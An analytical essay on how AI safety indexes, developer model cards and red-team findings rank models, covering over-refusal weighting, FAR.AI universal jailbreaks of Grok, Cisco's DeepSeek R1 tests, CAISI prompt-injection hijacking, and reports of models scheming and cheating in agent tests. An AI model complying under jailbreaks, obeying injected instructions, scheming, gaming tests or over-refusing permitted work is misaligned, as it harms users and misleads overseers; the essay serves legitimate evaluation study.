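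The harms come from a longer list of risks to businesses, which Artificial Analysis drew up with NVIDIA and Microsoft. Another 24 organisations supported the work, including the security companies Cisco, CrowdStrike and HiddenLayer, as well as Gray Swan and Scale. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are not among them.

Some of these partners have a stake in the results. NVIDIA makes the Nemotron models, and Artificial Analysis' *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released* (2026) mentions that the two companies jointly evaluated that model's intelligence and speed before its release. NVIDIA helped decide which risks belong on the list even though the firm rates its products, but this is not evidence that the Safety Index favours NVIDIA.

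The list's five broad areas are cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. Outside the index, Gray Swan's tracker uses nearly the same five for what it calls general risks. Gray Swan supported the list, so the match is not independent evidence that these are the right categories.

### How the weight decides the order

Suppose an index uses an ordinary weighted average,

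score = (1 − w) × R + w × C

where R is the refusal rate on harmful requests, C is the compliance rate on harmless ones, and w is the weight on harmless compliance. Two invented models take the test. Model A is cautious and model B is more willing to help.

| | Refuses harmful requests (R) | Answers harmless requests (C) | Score at w = 20% | Score at w = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 96% | 70% | 90.8 | 83.0 |
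| Model B | 88% | 94% | 89.2 | 91.0 |

A is safer by 1.6 points with a weight of 20%, but B is safer by 8 points with a weight of 50%, even though the models and their test results are the same.

The weight on harmless requests, w, determines how much complying with them counts relative to refusing harmful ones. At 20%, one point of refusal is worth four points of compliance, so A's 8-point lead on harmful requests outweighs B's 24-point lead on harmless ones. At 50%, the two count equally. The models tie when 8 × (1 − w) = 24 × w, which gives w = 25%, so raising the weight from 20% to 30% reverses their order.

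What would the right weight be? It depends on how often harmful requests occur and how bad each kind of mistake is. Let p be the share of requests on sensitive subjects that are harmful, L the damage from answering a harmful one, and K the damage from refusing a harmless one. The expected damage per request is

p × L × (1 − R) + (1 − p) × K × (1 − C).

Ranking models by the index gives the same order as ranking them by expected damage if

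(1 − w) ÷ w = (p × L) ÷ ((1 − p) × K).

If one sensitive request in a hundred is harmful, a weight of 20% implies that answering a harmful request is about 400 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. A weight of 50% implies that it is about 100 times as bad. A single weight can't be right for all the harms in an index, because even 400 seems far too low for help with a biological weapon but may be too high for information found in any textbook.

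A weighted average can also reward a model for refusing everything. With a refusal rate of 100% and a compliance rate of zero, the model scores 80 at w = 20%, while a model that refuses 75% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones scores 79. To prevent this, an index-maker could multiply the two rates instead of adding them, for example by using a weighted geometric mean, R^(1 − w) × C^w, which gives a model that refuses everything a score of zero.

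### Equal weights, unequal influence

A component's influence on the ranking depends on both its published weight and how much the models differ on it. Suppose all the leading models refuse between 97% and 99% of harmful requests but answer anywhere from 60% to 95% of harmless ones. If harmless compliance gets a fifth of the weight (w = 20%) and refusals get the rest, refusals can move the score by at most 1.6 points, while harmless compliance can move it by 7. Over-refusal would then decide most of the order despite its smaller weight. A saturated benchmark likewise hardly affects the ranking, because it adds about the same amount to every model's total.

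A real example is EuroSafeAI's *Safe AI Certificate for Europe and Humanity* (2026), a preliminary ranking of 17 models. EuroSafeAI defines safety as respect for human rights, support for democracy, historical accuracy and avoidance of socially harmful actions. These are largely the contested political questions that Artificial Analysis avoids. EuroSafeAI says it weights four dimensions equally, but it shows three scores per model, and every total is the average of those three.

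| Model | First score | Second score | Third score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74 | 100 | 68 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71 | 100 | 66 | 79 |
| GPT-5.5 | 59 | 100 | 68 | 76 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51 | 87 | 62 | 67 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 50 | 78 | 67 | 65 |
| Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent | 50 | 68 | 63 | 60 |

The top five models all have 100 on the second score, so most of the difference between them comes from the first. The last four models are within three points of one another on the first score, so their order depends largely on the second, where they range from 68 to 87. Claude's lead over GPT and Grok's last place therefore mainly reflect different scores, although both appear in the same column of totals.

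### What a buyer gains and loses

A composite adds nothing to its component scores except a decision about how much each should count. This helps a buyer who has no special requirements and wants to cut 56 models down to a handful, and it makes the buyer less likely to choose a model that refuses too much. Averaging can also reduce the effect of a lucky result on one test, provided the tests measure roughly the same thing.

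The ranking is most reliable when one model beats another on both refusal and harmless compliance, because the order is then the same whatever the weights. When each model leads on one of them, the buyer can calculate the weight at which they tie, as with A and B above, and decide whether to give refusal more or less weight than that. The calculation requires both scores for each model, and Artificial Analysis provides part of this by charting refusal rates separately from the index. Comparing an open-weight model with a closed one takes more care because the firm tests open-weight models without safety filters.

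The average can also hide a serious weakness. Ubicloud, a cloud company, scores models on five equally weighted dimensions: refusal of harmful requests, resistance to jailbreaks, resistance to prompt injection, data protection and factual accuracy. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 78.9 overall because it averages about 84 on four of these, but it scores only 59.0 for resistance to prompt injection. Someone building a chatbot that never reads outside material could reasonably ignore the weak result, but someone building an e-mail agent should set a minimum score for each dimension instead of relying on the average.

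Few readers will notice how a test treats prompts that a provider's filter blocks before they reach the model, but this rule can greatly change a score. Ubicloud leaves these prompts out of its calculation and reports them separately. Anthropic's filter blocked all of FAR.AI's plain requests, and FAR.AI counted this as a perfect result for Claude. Under Ubicloud's rule, Claude would have had no score on those requests.

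People rarely mention such details when they repeat a ranking. *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from the non-profit Center for AI Safety (CAIS), called Claude Opus 4.5 the safest frontier model of the time because it had the lowest score on the risk index in CAIS's own AI Dashboard. People remember "safest", though "lowest average on the tests we chose" would have been more accurate.

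## What developers claim, and how company reputations attach to models

The first safety figures for a new model often come from the company selling it. xAI published its report on Grok 4.5 on 14 July 2026, and FAR.AI's leaderboard followed 15 days later. In between, customers could consult xAI's own figure for how well the model resists jailbreaks.

### How a release builds a safety claim

Developers usually publish these figures in a system card. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, called the cards an industry standard but reported that xAI had launched Grok 4 without one.

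xAI has published cards since then, and they show how much of a safety claim the developer controls. In xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company reports on a test of requests that violate its safety policy. xAI wrote the policy, assembled the requests and had a separate AI model grade the answers. This is a sensible way for a company to check its own work. But another developer will have a different policy and different requests, so the two companies' refusal rates can't be compared.

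Developers also choose which of their results to compare with those of rivals. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) compares Grok's score with competing models' scores on every test of coding, engineering and office work, but gives only Grok's result on the jailbreak test. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar imbalance across the industry, with almost all leading developers reporting results on capability benchmarks while responsible-AI benchmarking has not kept up with the technology.

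The *Grok 4.5 Model Card* compares Grok's refusals with those of rivals on only one test, HackerBench, a set of hacking tasks that xAI built itself and on which Grok does best. Grok complied with 7.8% of the requests that xAI thinks a model should refuse, against 22.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 25.0% for GPT-5.5. In the first version of the card, xAI labelled these figures "Harmful Compliance". Six days later, it kept the figures but changed the label to "Harmful/Dual-Use Compliance", explaining that the set includes borderline requests and ones with legitimate uses.

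Under the old label, GPT-5.5 seemed to help with a quarter of harmful hacking requests. Under the new one, many of those may be requests that OpenAI, unlike xAI, deliberately allows because security engineers make them. The test would then partly measure how far a rival's policy differs from xAI's. FAR.AI's results also count against that first impression, since it found no universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 in cyber or any other domain.

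xAI made other changes that affect the meaning of its figures. In the first version it said that it had run a multiple-choice test of dangerous biological and chemical knowledge with the release safeguards on. In the revision it said that it had run the tests in that part of the card without safeguards, unless it stated otherwise, but the scores were again identical. With safeguards on, a high score would mean that the product itself answers such questions. Without them, it would mean only that the underlying model knows the answers.

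When developers compare safety results, they usually compare a new model with their own previous one. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* does this for several tests. Its figures are the percentage of cases in which the model gave the wrong kind of answer, so lower is better.

| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| xAI's standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| StrongREJECT, a public jailbreak benchmark | 1.5% | 3.9% |
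| Plain harmful requests | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Self-harm conversations | 0.50% | 0.84% |

xAI could truthfully announce that compliance under jailbreaks had fallen by about 95%, or that it had more than doubled. Readers of the Grok 4.5 card saw only the 0.73%, because xAI did not include a StrongREJECT result in it.

The 95% improvement may also compare results from different attacks. xAI described its standard set of jailbreaks as "continuously updated", yet it reported the same 0.73% for Grok 4.5 in both cards. Either the set had not changed, xAI retested Grok 4.5 and got an identical result, or it reused the old figure and the two columns come from different attacks.

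Companies then sum up their results in a phrase. xAI wrote that Grok 4.5 "stays robust" under "intense adversarial pressure", which sounds absolute, but xAI doesn't define how low the compliance rate has to be before a model counts as robust. OpenAI (2025) wrote that GPT-5 "shows substantial improvements" in areas including resistance to misuse. This compares GPT-5 with earlier OpenAI models, so a rival's model could still do better.

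xAI also advertises that its safeguards stay out of the way. It calls them "non-intrusive" and promises never to "silently downgrade intelligence or fall back to other models". Its charts label Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 "with fallback", so this is probably a dig at Anthropic. A customer could come away from the same card believing that Grok is hard to misuse and that it rarely gets in the way, and could repeat whichever half they care about.

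Anthropic publishes longer risk reports as well as system cards. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the August 2026 report, which covers three dangers in 186 pages: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. Such a report can set out an argument that outsiders can check step by step, but it doesn't produce a score that could be used to rank Claude against Grok.

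### How 0.73% and 385 jailbreaks can both be right

FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 the week xAI published the model's card. Timm and colleagues found that 385 of 500 hand-built attacks (77%) were universal jailbreaks, meaning they worked on most harmful requests in at least one domain. A random search found another 63. xAI, by contrast, reported that Grok complied less than 1% of the time.

| | xAI | FAR.AI |
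|---|---|---|
| Attacks | A "broad" in-house set of unstated size | 1,000 random and 500 hand-built combinations |
| Requests | "Should-refuse prompts", number and subjects unstated | 360, on weapons and hacking |
| What the result counts | Share of prompts Grok complied with, over all attacks | Attacks that work on more than 75% of a domain's requests |
| Result | 0.73% | 63 random, 385 hand-built |

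The two results differ most in what they count. A low average compliance rate doesn't rule out an almost universal jailbreak. Suppose a developer tries 100 attacks equally often, and one works on 73% of the prompts while the other 99 never work. The average compliance rate is 0.73%, but an attacker who finds the one that works can get help with most requests.

We can also calculate an average success rate for FAR.AI's random search. Each of the 63 universal jailbreaks worked on at least 54 of the 360 requests. Even if every other attack had failed on every request, the average over the 1,000 random attacks would be at least about 0.95%, not far from xAI's figure. The real average must be higher, because attacks below the 75% cut-off also had some successes.

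The same calculation for the hand-built attacks gives an average of at least 11.6%, about 16 times xAI's figure. Averaging can't explain a gap that large, so the two tests must differ in other ways.

One likely difference is how closely the attacks resembled those used in Grok's training. According to the Grok 4.20 card, xAI uses adversarial attacks in training, and models tend to do well on tests that resemble their training. FAR.AI rewrote known jailbreaks and combined several techniques in one prompt. Timm and colleagues advise developers to test such combinations, since a model that resists each technique separately may fail when they are combined.

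The requests probably differed as well. xAI tested plain harmful requests using questions with harmful intent, although it sometimes hid that intent well. Half of FAR.AI's requests are technical questions that don't state a purpose.

The two teams may also have tested different systems. xAI wrote that Grok 4.5 "may be augmented" with filters that block some dangerous subjects, and specified in the later card that these run on "some deployment surfaces". FAR.AI used the interface that xAI sells to software developers. xAI doesn't say which filters were on in its jailbreak test, but if it used filters that those customers don't get, each figure could be accurate for the system tested.

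Errors by FAR.AI's judge are a less likely explanation. In a check against human labels, the judge counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes. Scattered false positives at that rate would not make an attack appear to work on three quarters of the requests.

FAR.AI's results on biology fit xAI's account of special filters for biological weapons. FAR.AI found no universal biological jailbreak for Grok 4.5 by either method, whereas its hand-built attacks had produced ten for the earlier Grok 4.3. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. A company could have used these results to show either progress or decline, depending on which comparison it chose to publish.

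FAR.AI's result matters more for judging the risk from a determined attacker, because attackers keep the methods that work and drop the rest. xAI's figure supports the narrower claim that the jailbreaks in xAI's own collection rarely work on Grok 4.5. That is useful to know, but it is a much weaker claim than that the model "stays robust".

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

A developer's tests would be more useful for comparisons if it ran them on rival models and published the results. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in the summer of 2025, each running its internal safety tests on the other's public models with some external safeguards relaxed so they would not interfere. OpenAI compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models, the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini and the non-reasoning models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Both companies have since replaced these models.

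OpenAI found no overall winner:

- The Claude models were best at keeping to a developer's instructions when a user tried to talk them out of it.
- o3 and o4-mini did better than Claude on jailbreaks.
- On difficult factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer as often as 70% of the time. o3 and o4-mini declined less and made more false statements.
- o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of scheming, meaning deceptive pursuit of a goal.

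Some of the test material favoured one company's models. For the test of conflicting instructions, OpenAI took conversations that its red-teamers had found to work against particular OpenAI models and replayed them word for word to Claude. This partly explains Claude's good result, as OpenAI acknowledged. The main jailbreak test may have favoured OpenAI's models. It used 60 questions, each disguised in about 20 ways, on subjects that OpenAI's policies prohibit, and OpenAI trains its own models on those policies.

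After reviewing many of the grading errors by hand, OpenAI concluded that they caused most of Claude's apparent weakness on jailbreaks. An automatic grader had put both Claude models slightly behind o3 and o4-mini. In one case, a landlord asked for a polite way to turn away families and disabled people. Claude Sonnet 4 refused outright, and the grader marked this as resisting the attack. Claude Opus 4 explained how to screen tenants lawfully, and the grader marked this as a failure. The grader made such mistakes with every model, but more often with Claude.

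A real difference between the models remained in one class of attack, which presents a harmful request as a question about the past. The Claude models were more vulnerable to this attack than to any other, while o3 mostly resisted it. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 complied more consistently than the Claude models or o3.

Anthropic's half of the exchange was also favourable to OpenAI. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reports that Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned overall as its own models, but saw "concerning behavior" in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) adds that o4-mini, like GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, was more willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse, so a model can evidently do well overall and still have this weakness.

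These findings are more credible because both companies reported results that favored a competitor. They also show that a company's name predicted little about how its models behaved. Both companies reported that o3 was far harder to misuse than GPT-4o, although OpenAI made both and was offering both in ChatGPT at the time. A customer who had heard that "OpenAI's models" did well would have needed to know which one they were using.

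OpenAI warned readers not to treat the results as an "apples-to-apples" comparison or make sweeping claims based on them. But it presented Anthropic's findings as external validation of its work on reasoning models and recommended the newly launched GPT-5 in the opening paragraph. Reporters repeated the companies' language. PYMNTS, for example, used OpenAI's description of the exchange as a "first-of-its-kind joint evaluation".

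### What the company grades measure

The best-known grades for AI companies come from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For its Summer 2026 index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains:

- risk assessment: how thoroughly the company tests for dangerous abilities, and whether it lets outsiders test;
- current harms: benchmark results, privacy, watermarking, safety incidents and military use;
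- safety frameworks: the company's published rules for identifying and handling severe risks;
- existential safety: its plans and research for keeping very powerful AI under control;
- governance and accountability: its legal structure and protection for whistleblowers;
- information sharing: what it publishes, which voluntary commitments it has made and how it lobbies.

The grades follow the American system, in which an A is worth 4.0 and an F can cover any score below 0.7.

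| Company | Overall grade | Score | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | C- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F |

Only four of the 37 indicators are benchmark results for models, and all four are in the current harms domain. If all domains counted equally, and all indicators counted equally within their domain, these four would make up about 7% of the overall grade. The experts choose their own weights, so the true share is unknown. Still, most of the evidence concerns how a company behaves.

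Companies rank differently on current harms, the one domain that includes model tests, than they do overall. Meta comes fourth overall, ahead of the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, but does worse than both in this domain. The Institute also noted that Alibaba's benchmark performance was stronger than expected.

Companies earn credit for being open with the Institute. One indicator is whether a company returned the index's survey, and the five that did are the top five in the ranking. This may be because careful companies are more willing to answer questions. But answering also gives the experts more to reward, so a company that doesn't respond may look worse than it is.

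Other indicators have little to do with the safety of using a chatbot. The panel criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran. This criticism has no bearing on how well Claude resists jailbreaks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that he did not know how the military had used the company's system, but that the reported use would not have crossed Anthropic's red lines because a human made the final decision.

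In its two-page summary of the index, the Future of Life Institute says it wants to make safety practices comparable and so create "reputational pressure" on companies. This is a reasonable aim for a group that wants companies to behave better, but it favours a simple ranking, and people drop its qualifications as they repeat it.

Anthropic's C+ shows how a company's grade can affect its models' reputation. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, began by calling Anthropic "the safest AI company in the world, according to independent experts". The experts had given it the best of nine mostly poor grades. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) began instead with how low the top grade was. Both openings are defensible, but a reader of the first is more likely to conclude that Claude is safe. The Institute itself blurs the distinction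 between company and model when it writes that Mistral "scored dead last on safety", since it had mostly graded Mistral's practices and not its models.

### From the company to the model

Company grades might still be a useful guide to models, since a company with a serious safety team and regular outside testing should, on average, build better safeguards. FAR.AI's results seem to support this. Of the four companies whose models it tested, Anthropic and OpenAI have the highest grades, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for their models. Google DeepMind comes next on both measures, and xAI is last on both.

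Four companies are too few to establish much. They can be ranked in 24 ways, and two of those would fit FAR.AI's result because Claude and GPT tied, so a random ranking would match one time in twelve. The agreement may also have a cause other than good practice, since money pays for both policy staff and filters. The Institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Krishan that the top three might do well because they are "the richest companies who've been at this the longest".

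The pattern is weaker in Gray Swan's results. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest of the 24 models to break in its November 2026 challenge, although Anthropic has a higher company grade than OpenAI. A company's grade is even less useful for choosing between two of its own models. In Gray Swan reports dated only six days apart, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of agent tests and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

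A company's record is more useful for questions that no test of a finished model can answer, such as whether the developer will disclose an incident or keep a promise that becomes expensive. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, a group that includes the leaders of its index, had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause development unilaterally if their systems approached certain danger levels. This should matter to a customer who depends on a supplier for years, even if the current model does well on every jailbreak test.

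Company grades also go out of date faster than they appear to. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, almost six weeks before xAI published its card for Grok 4.5 and more than five months before Gray Swan reported on GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon. Anyone who uses the summer grades to judge those models is relying on evidence of what their developers did before releasing them.

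## How single red-team findings become reputations

A company's grade draws on many kinds of evidence, but a single test can damage a model's reputation within days. This happened to DeepSeek R1, a model from a Chinese start-up, at the end of January 2025. The technology company Cisco reported that it had got R1 to help with all 50 of the harmful goals it tried. Two American models had done almost as badly on the same test, but the headlines were about DeepSeek.

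### What one successful attack proves

A successful attack proves that α, the true success probability, is above zero for an attacker of that kind. This refutes a developer's claim that nobody can make the model do such a thing.

A single red-team finding doesn't show how often the attack works. A jailbreak that succeeds once in 10,000 tries can produce the same screenshot as one that succeeds every time. The finding also doesn't show that rival models would have resisted, unless someone attacks them with similar effort and publishes the failed attempts as well as the successful ones.

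Cisco's test was better evidence than a screenshot because it produced a rate and included other models. People dropped most of that information as they repeated the result.

### Fifty goals and a 100% success rate

Cisco and researchers from the University of Pennsylvania drew 50 harmful goals at random from the 400 in the full HarmBench, which is larger than the set on the HELM leaderboard, and ran an automatic jailbreaking program on each. A goal counted as a success if the program found a jailbreak for it. Cisco doesn't say how many tries the program had, although that number can greatly affect the success rate. Software looked for refusals, and people helped verify the jailbreaks. The assessment cost less than $50.

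Cisco put the other models' results in a chart, and news reports repeated some of them. Capacity Media's *DeepSeek failed all safety tests, responding to harmful prompts, Cisco data reveals* gives the figure for Claude, and Futurism gives the figures for Llama and o1-preview.

| Model | Attack success rate | Goals out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 100% | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 96% | 48 |
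| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 86% | 43 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 36% | 18 |
| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 26% | 13 |

It is unclear which model the 86% refers to. TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims* attributes it to "GPT 1.5 Pro", a model that does not exist. The name seems to merge GPT-4o with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Readers who commented under Cisco's article took the figure to be OpenAI's, and one pointed out that Llama and GPT-4o had hardly done better than DeepSeek.

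Cisco wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly" with other leading models, which had shown "at least partial resistance". This is literally true, since Llama resisted on two of 50 goals. But in its text, Cisco singles out only one rival for its resistance: o1, the model with the best result. The table shows two groups, with R1, Llama and GPT-4o in the weaker one.

Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods, including reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning, "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". Cisco's test gives little support for this. o1-preview, the only other reasoning model tested, had the lowest attack success rate, while Llama, which is not a reasoning model, did almost as badly as R1. A simpler explanation is that DeepSeek put little effort into safeguards.

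Like the security vendors that run leaderboards, Cisco had a commercial interest. It advised businesses to buy "third-party guardrails", and it offers AI Defense, a product that tests models by a similar method. This interest may help explain why Cisco led with the most alarming number, but it is no reason to doubt the 50 jailbreaks.

### How the press retold it

Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an ‘F’ in Safety From Researchers* presented the attack success rate as a school grade, though Cisco had not given one. On the same scale, Llama, at 96%, would presumably also have received an F.

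Cisco had shown that a program searching for a way to achieve each of 50 goals always found one. Fortune (2025) confused these goals with the attacks when it wrote that the researchers had used "50 common 'jailbreak' prompts". If 50 well-known jailbreaks had all worked, R1 would have had almost no defence against anything in circulation.

Capacity Media said that rival models' guardrails had blocked the malicious prompts, although Claude had failed on 18 goals and o1-preview on 13. Futurism was more careful, reporting that Llama had "flunked almost as badly". Readers could learn that DeepSeek was not the only weak model, but usually only by reading past the headline.

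Cisco's own researchers Conley and Chang (2026) have since warned in *Proprietary Problems* that an attack success rate from single messages may be an insufficient basis for security decisions. Their subtitle says that closed models "collapse" under repeated pressure, so this time the dramatic wording described DeepSeek's competitors.

### Whether DeepSeek deserved its reputation

Eight months after Cisco's test, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards agency NIST, published a broader comparison of three DeepSeek models with four from OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, answered 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times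 as likely as agents built on the American models to be hijacked through prompt injection. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing e-mails and gave away users' passwords.

These results support the claim that DeepSeek's models were much easier to jailbreak than the leading American models of September 2025. They don't show that R1 was uniquely vulnerable in January, because CAISI did not test Llama or GPT-4o.

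CAISI had a stake in the outcome. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate Chinese models, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results by saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) quoted a broader reaction, that "PRC models are easier to subvert", which extended a finding about three models from one company to a whole country. But a gap of 94% to 8% is too large to dismiss as the result of a favourable choice of questions, and researchers outside government found a similar weakness the following spring.

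*Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) describes FAR.AI's attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model refused every harmful request the team made in plain words. Three simple attacks then succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain, including biological weapons and hacking. The quickest took about 15 minutes of an attacker's time and the slowest about two and a half hours. The paper reports no results for other models, so it shows that V4-Pro's safeguards were weak but not how they compared.

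CAISI's own evaluation of V4-Pro adds nothing on this point. In May 2026 CAISI published results on the model's abilities and cost, and none on jailbreaks or hijacking. It returned to security in July with CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model from another Chinese company. The results are hard to fit to a reputation for Chinese models in general:

- None of the publicly available hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2.
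- GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 malicious hacking requests, even under the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks.
- It never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten tasks that involved building software exploits.
- It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones.

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was "potentially more robust" against jailbreaks and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it tested, which included DeepSeek V4. The comparison with American models is less even, because CAISI ran those with their developers' filters on and ran the Chinese models without added filters, as a customer hosting a downloaded copy would. Anyone who hosts an open-weight model can also remove its trained refusals, so resistance to jailbreaks offers limited protection against misuse.

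DeepSeek's reputation for weak safeguards has held up through a year and a half of tests by different groups. R1 does not look uniquely bad in Cisco's own chart, though, and CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 suggest that it was not typical of Chinese models either.

### Four platforms and no names

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (GAO-27-108814), became public on 18 November. The testers obtained an attack plan from each platform and judged all four plans feasible.

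According to Bot Mutiny's *GAO Says ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok Each Produced Feasible Attack Plans* (2026), GAO chose the four most used platforms, randomly assigned each to one of two scenarios, a bombing or an attack on the electrical grid, and published each platform's results under a letter from A to D. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that GAO tested each platform once.

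Every platform's safeguards responded by refusing, removing information or suspending accounts. The testers got around them with common techniques and had each plan in under 12 hours. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander. FAR.AI's test did not include checks this extensive. GAO also noted that the information was not new, but that the platforms assembled it in hours instead of weeks or months.

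Readers could not rank the platforms from these results, even with the names attached. All four failed, each was tested only once, and two faced a different task from the other two. But because all four failed, the failures were probably not flukes. If each platform had only a one-in-ten chance of failing its test, all four would fail about once in 10,000 times. If each had an even chance, all four would fail once in 16 times.

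Claude and ChatGPT are on GAO's list, although FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either company's flagship model a few months later. Both findings can be true, because GAO's testers needed only one plan, not a reusable attack, and could spend hours on it. The models may also have changed between the two tests, since all four companies told GAO they had improved their safeguards after the spring.

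The news coverage was fairly accurate. Dille (2026) writes in the opening summary of *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* that safeguards "failed to prevent" the plans, which is correct but leaves out that the safeguards had reacted each time. ABC News put "despite safeguards" in its headline. Because GAO had withheld the names, nobody could use the report to give one company an F, and the criticism fell on the industry as a whole.

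### Ten minutes or seven hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has broken more systems than GAO and, like GAO, does not name them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, states that AISI's red-teamers found universal jailbreaks for every system they had tested. If every model can be broken, breaking a particular one is little evidence of how it compares with others. AISI therefore also reports how long its experts needed to find the jailbreaks.

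For two leading systems released six months apart, AISI's team took 10 minutes to find a working attack on the first and more than seven hours on the second. Both attacks sought help with biological misuse and eventually worked about equally well. An already public attack was enough for the first system, but the team had to invent one for the second, which AISI expects would take a novice far longer.

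Xander Davies, who works on these tests, gave further comparisons in his talk *State of Jailbreaks*. Among the latest models from different developers, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours. The gap within a single model could be even wider, with about five hours needed for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

Davies uses this to explain why people hold such different views of the same model. A system card may show that a model strongly resists requests about biological weapons, and soon after the release someone may post a toxic answer from it on social media. Both the card and the post can be accurate, because the developer concentrated its defences on a few dangerous subjects. People will think the model is hard or easy to break depending on whether they read the card or the post.

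Davies admits that expert time is a rough measure, since it depends on who is attacking and which attacks they already know. It is still far more informative than "broken" or "not broken". AISI says its report is not meant to compare specific models or developers, so a buyer can learn that models differ widely but not which one to choose.

The same findings can also be summarized in very different ways. When it announced the report, the UK government acknowledged that every system remained vulnerable but spoke of "huge strides". Davies told his audience that, against dedicated attackers, "we're a long way from cracking it".

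### The effect of unequal attention

Suppose two models are equally safe, and each fails on 1% of attempts to jailbreak it. People attack the first 20 times and the second, which is famous, 500 times. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is the chance of failure per attempt and n is the number of attempts. It comes to 18% for the first model and 99% for the second. One failure is enough for a headline, so the famous model will almost certainly get one and the other probably won't.

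Making the famous model safer helps less than one might expect:

| Model | Chance of failure per attempt | Attempts | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little-known | 1% | 20 | 18% |
| Famous, equally safe | 1% | 500 | 99% |
| Famous, ten times safer | 0.1% | 500 | 39% |
| Famous, 25 times safer | 0.04% | 500 | 18% |

The famous model faces 25 times as many attacks, so it has to be 25 times less likely to fail on each one to have the same chance of a clean record. In practice, people copy one another's jailbreaks, so the attempts are not independent. 500 attempts may contain only a few dozen distinct ideas, which reduces the famous model's disadvantage, though skilled attackers may also prefer famous targets, which increases it.

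A clean record is weak evidence that a model is safe if few people have attacked it. If 20 independent attacks all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

Attention influenced which models got tested in the cases above. Cisco chose R1 because it had dominated the news for a week and there had been little discussion of its security. GAO chose its four platforms because they were the most used, so its findings leave out less popular chatbots, however unsafe.

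Cisco ran the same kind of attack on the other models, so unequal attention doesn't explain R1's 100% failure rate. It helps explain, though, why the headlines named DeepSeek and not Llama, which failed on only two fewer goals. Testing several models the same way removes much of the bias from unequal attention, if people report all the results.

### What single findings are good for

A benchmark can test only for failures that somebody has already thought of. Benchmark developers often learn about new failures from individual findings, as Gray Swan does from its Arena. Based on its experiments on agent hijacking, CAISI similarly advises testers to keep adapting their attacks, because red teaming can reveal other weaknesses in systems that resist known attacks.

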